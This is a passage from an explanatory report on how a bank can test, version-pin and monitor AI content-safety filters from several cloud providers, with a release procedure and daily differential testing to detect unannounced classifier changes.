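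Disagreements also differ in the harm they cause. One candidate for a backup might disagree with the main service on 80 messages, all mild insults that the candidate blocks unnecessarily. Another might disagree on only 10, all threats that it lets through. If a blocked insult has a weight of 1 under the specification and a missed threat has a weight of 20, the first candidate's total is 80 and the second's is 200, so the second is the worse choice even though it agrees with the main service more often.

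The bank also has to correct for the mix of texts in its test set. Say the backends disagree on 1% of ordinary messages and 20% of near-boundary ones. In a test set with equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 10.5%. If near-boundary messages make up only 2% of real traffic, the rate that customers will experience is

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20% ≈ 1.4%

### A release procedure

1. Fix every software version that the provider allows, and store the version with each result.
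2. Keep the current backend blocking, and run the new one on the same traffic in a log-only mode.
3. Compare the decisions, and sort the disagreements by rule and cause.
4. Choose the new backend's thresholds on one set of labeled messages.
5. Write down the margins, then test the finished configuration on a second labeled set.
6. If it passes, move a small share of customers to the new backend, and then the rest.
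7. Repeat the test after every change by the provider, the gateway or the bank.

If the configuration fails on the second set and the bank adjusts it until it passes, that set is no longer an independent check, and the bank needs a third.

Providers limit the log-only step in different ways. Foundry can annotate text without blocking it for models, but Microsoft says it can't do this for agents. For an agent, the bank could instead send the text directly to Azure AI Content Safety. Responses from Google's integrated service don't show which Model Armor filter acted, so the bank has to call Model Armor directly to compare results for each rule. Bedrock's InvokeGuardrailChecks suits comparisons well because it never blocks, but AWS offers it in only two European regions, London and Stockholm.

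Log-only results also become less realistic as a conversation continues. If the new backend would have blocked the second message, the customer might never have written the third.

### What the bank can hold still

The next table shows which parts of each backend the bank can fix, according to the providers' documentation.

| Backend | The bank can fix | Can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock Guardrails | Its own settings | Detection models |
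| Foundry guardrails | Its own settings | Classifiers |
| Azure Language (PII) | Model version | The default version, if the bank doesn't choose one |
| Gemini filters | The Gemini model, and its filter with it | The filter on the next model |
| Model Armor | Filter version, for a limited time | Sensitive-data and malicious-link filters |
| OpenAI moderation | A dated version of the model | The model behind the "latest" name |
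| Open guard model on the bank's machines | Model, policy and software | Nothing, unless the bank changes it |

On Bedrock, the same guardrail version can give different results in March and in June because AWS updates its models automatically. AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* describes a version as a snapshot of the guardrail. The bank can use it to return to earlier settings, but it doesn't stop these updates.

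Microsoft's guide to Foundry guardrails recommends measuring again after every change to a guardrail, but it describes no way to keep the classifiers at a fixed version. When Donoher retried the blocked prompt a couple of weeks later, it passed every time, although neither the prompt nor the settings had changed. A volunteer moderator replied that Microsoft can adjust the classifiers without changing the interface version and publishes no complete list of such updates. The reply is not an official statement, but it fits what Donoher saw. For PII detection in Azure Language, Microsoft uses the latest generally available model by default but lets customers choose a version.

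OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page lists one dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, and the name "omni-moderation-latest". OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service and warns that policies based on scores may need recalibration. A bank with its own score cutoffs should therefore use the dated name.

Model Armor has the most detailed versioning system. Google Cloud's *Set the filter version* defines "Latest" as the newest version, "Stable" as the default for production, and "Legacy" as a former Stable version that remains available for 90 days. A bank that selects Stable gets each new Stable version automatically. A bank that selects a number keeps that version until Google retires it, after which Model Armor checks the text with the Stable version. Versions 1 and 2 retire on December 17, 2026. If the bank has selected version 2 and does nothing, its calls will still work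 on December 18 but will use version 3.

Even a numbered version may change while it is labeled Latest. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* lists an upgrade to version 3's harm filters on July 20, 2026, two months after its release, and improvements to version 4 on November 12. Version 3 apparently became Stable in September, and the history lists no changes to it since. The bank should therefore run its final test after a version becomes Stable. It should also check the version in each region, because Seoul still had version 1 as Stable when most other regions had version 3. Model Armor includes the version in every response, so the bank can log it.

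Gateways need the same care, because updating one can also change what is detected. The release notes in *AI GCP Model Armor*, the manual page for the Kong gateway's connection to Google, list several fixes that did this. Before December 2025, the gateway failed to detect violations that Google's sensitive-data filter had found. In August 2026, Kong fixed a fault that stopped its guardrails from reading the prompt in some requests written in OpenAI's format. A bank that updated its gateway at the same time as a provider updated its filter would have trouble telling which update had changed the results.

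### Noticing a change that nobody announced

Unannounced changes are common enough to plan for. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Did the Model Change?*, examined 36 cases across commercial machine-learning services and found significant shifts in 12. Some services had become less accurate. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found undocumented changes in how models moderate different topics.

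The bank can watch for such changes with differential testing, by treating yesterday's backend and today's as the two programs. Google's engineers use the method in this way to compare two versions of their own software, according to Gulzar, Zhu and Han, in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*. The bank would send the same 300 saved messages to each backend every day and compare the decisions with the previous day's. If an update changes the decision on 1% of messages like these, the chance that at least one of the 300 changes is

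1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

An update that affects only one rare kind of message could still go unnoticed, so the 300 texts should include many near-boundary ones. A small shift in a classifier's scores is also most likely to change the decision on these texts.

When the daily test raises an alarm, the bank should first resend the affected messages to rule out noise, then repeat the full comparison. If the new classifier is worse, on Model Armor the bank can return to an earlier version, but only while that version is still available. On Bedrock, an older guardrail version restores the settings but not the old classifier, so the bank would have to choose new thresholds or move traffic to its backup.
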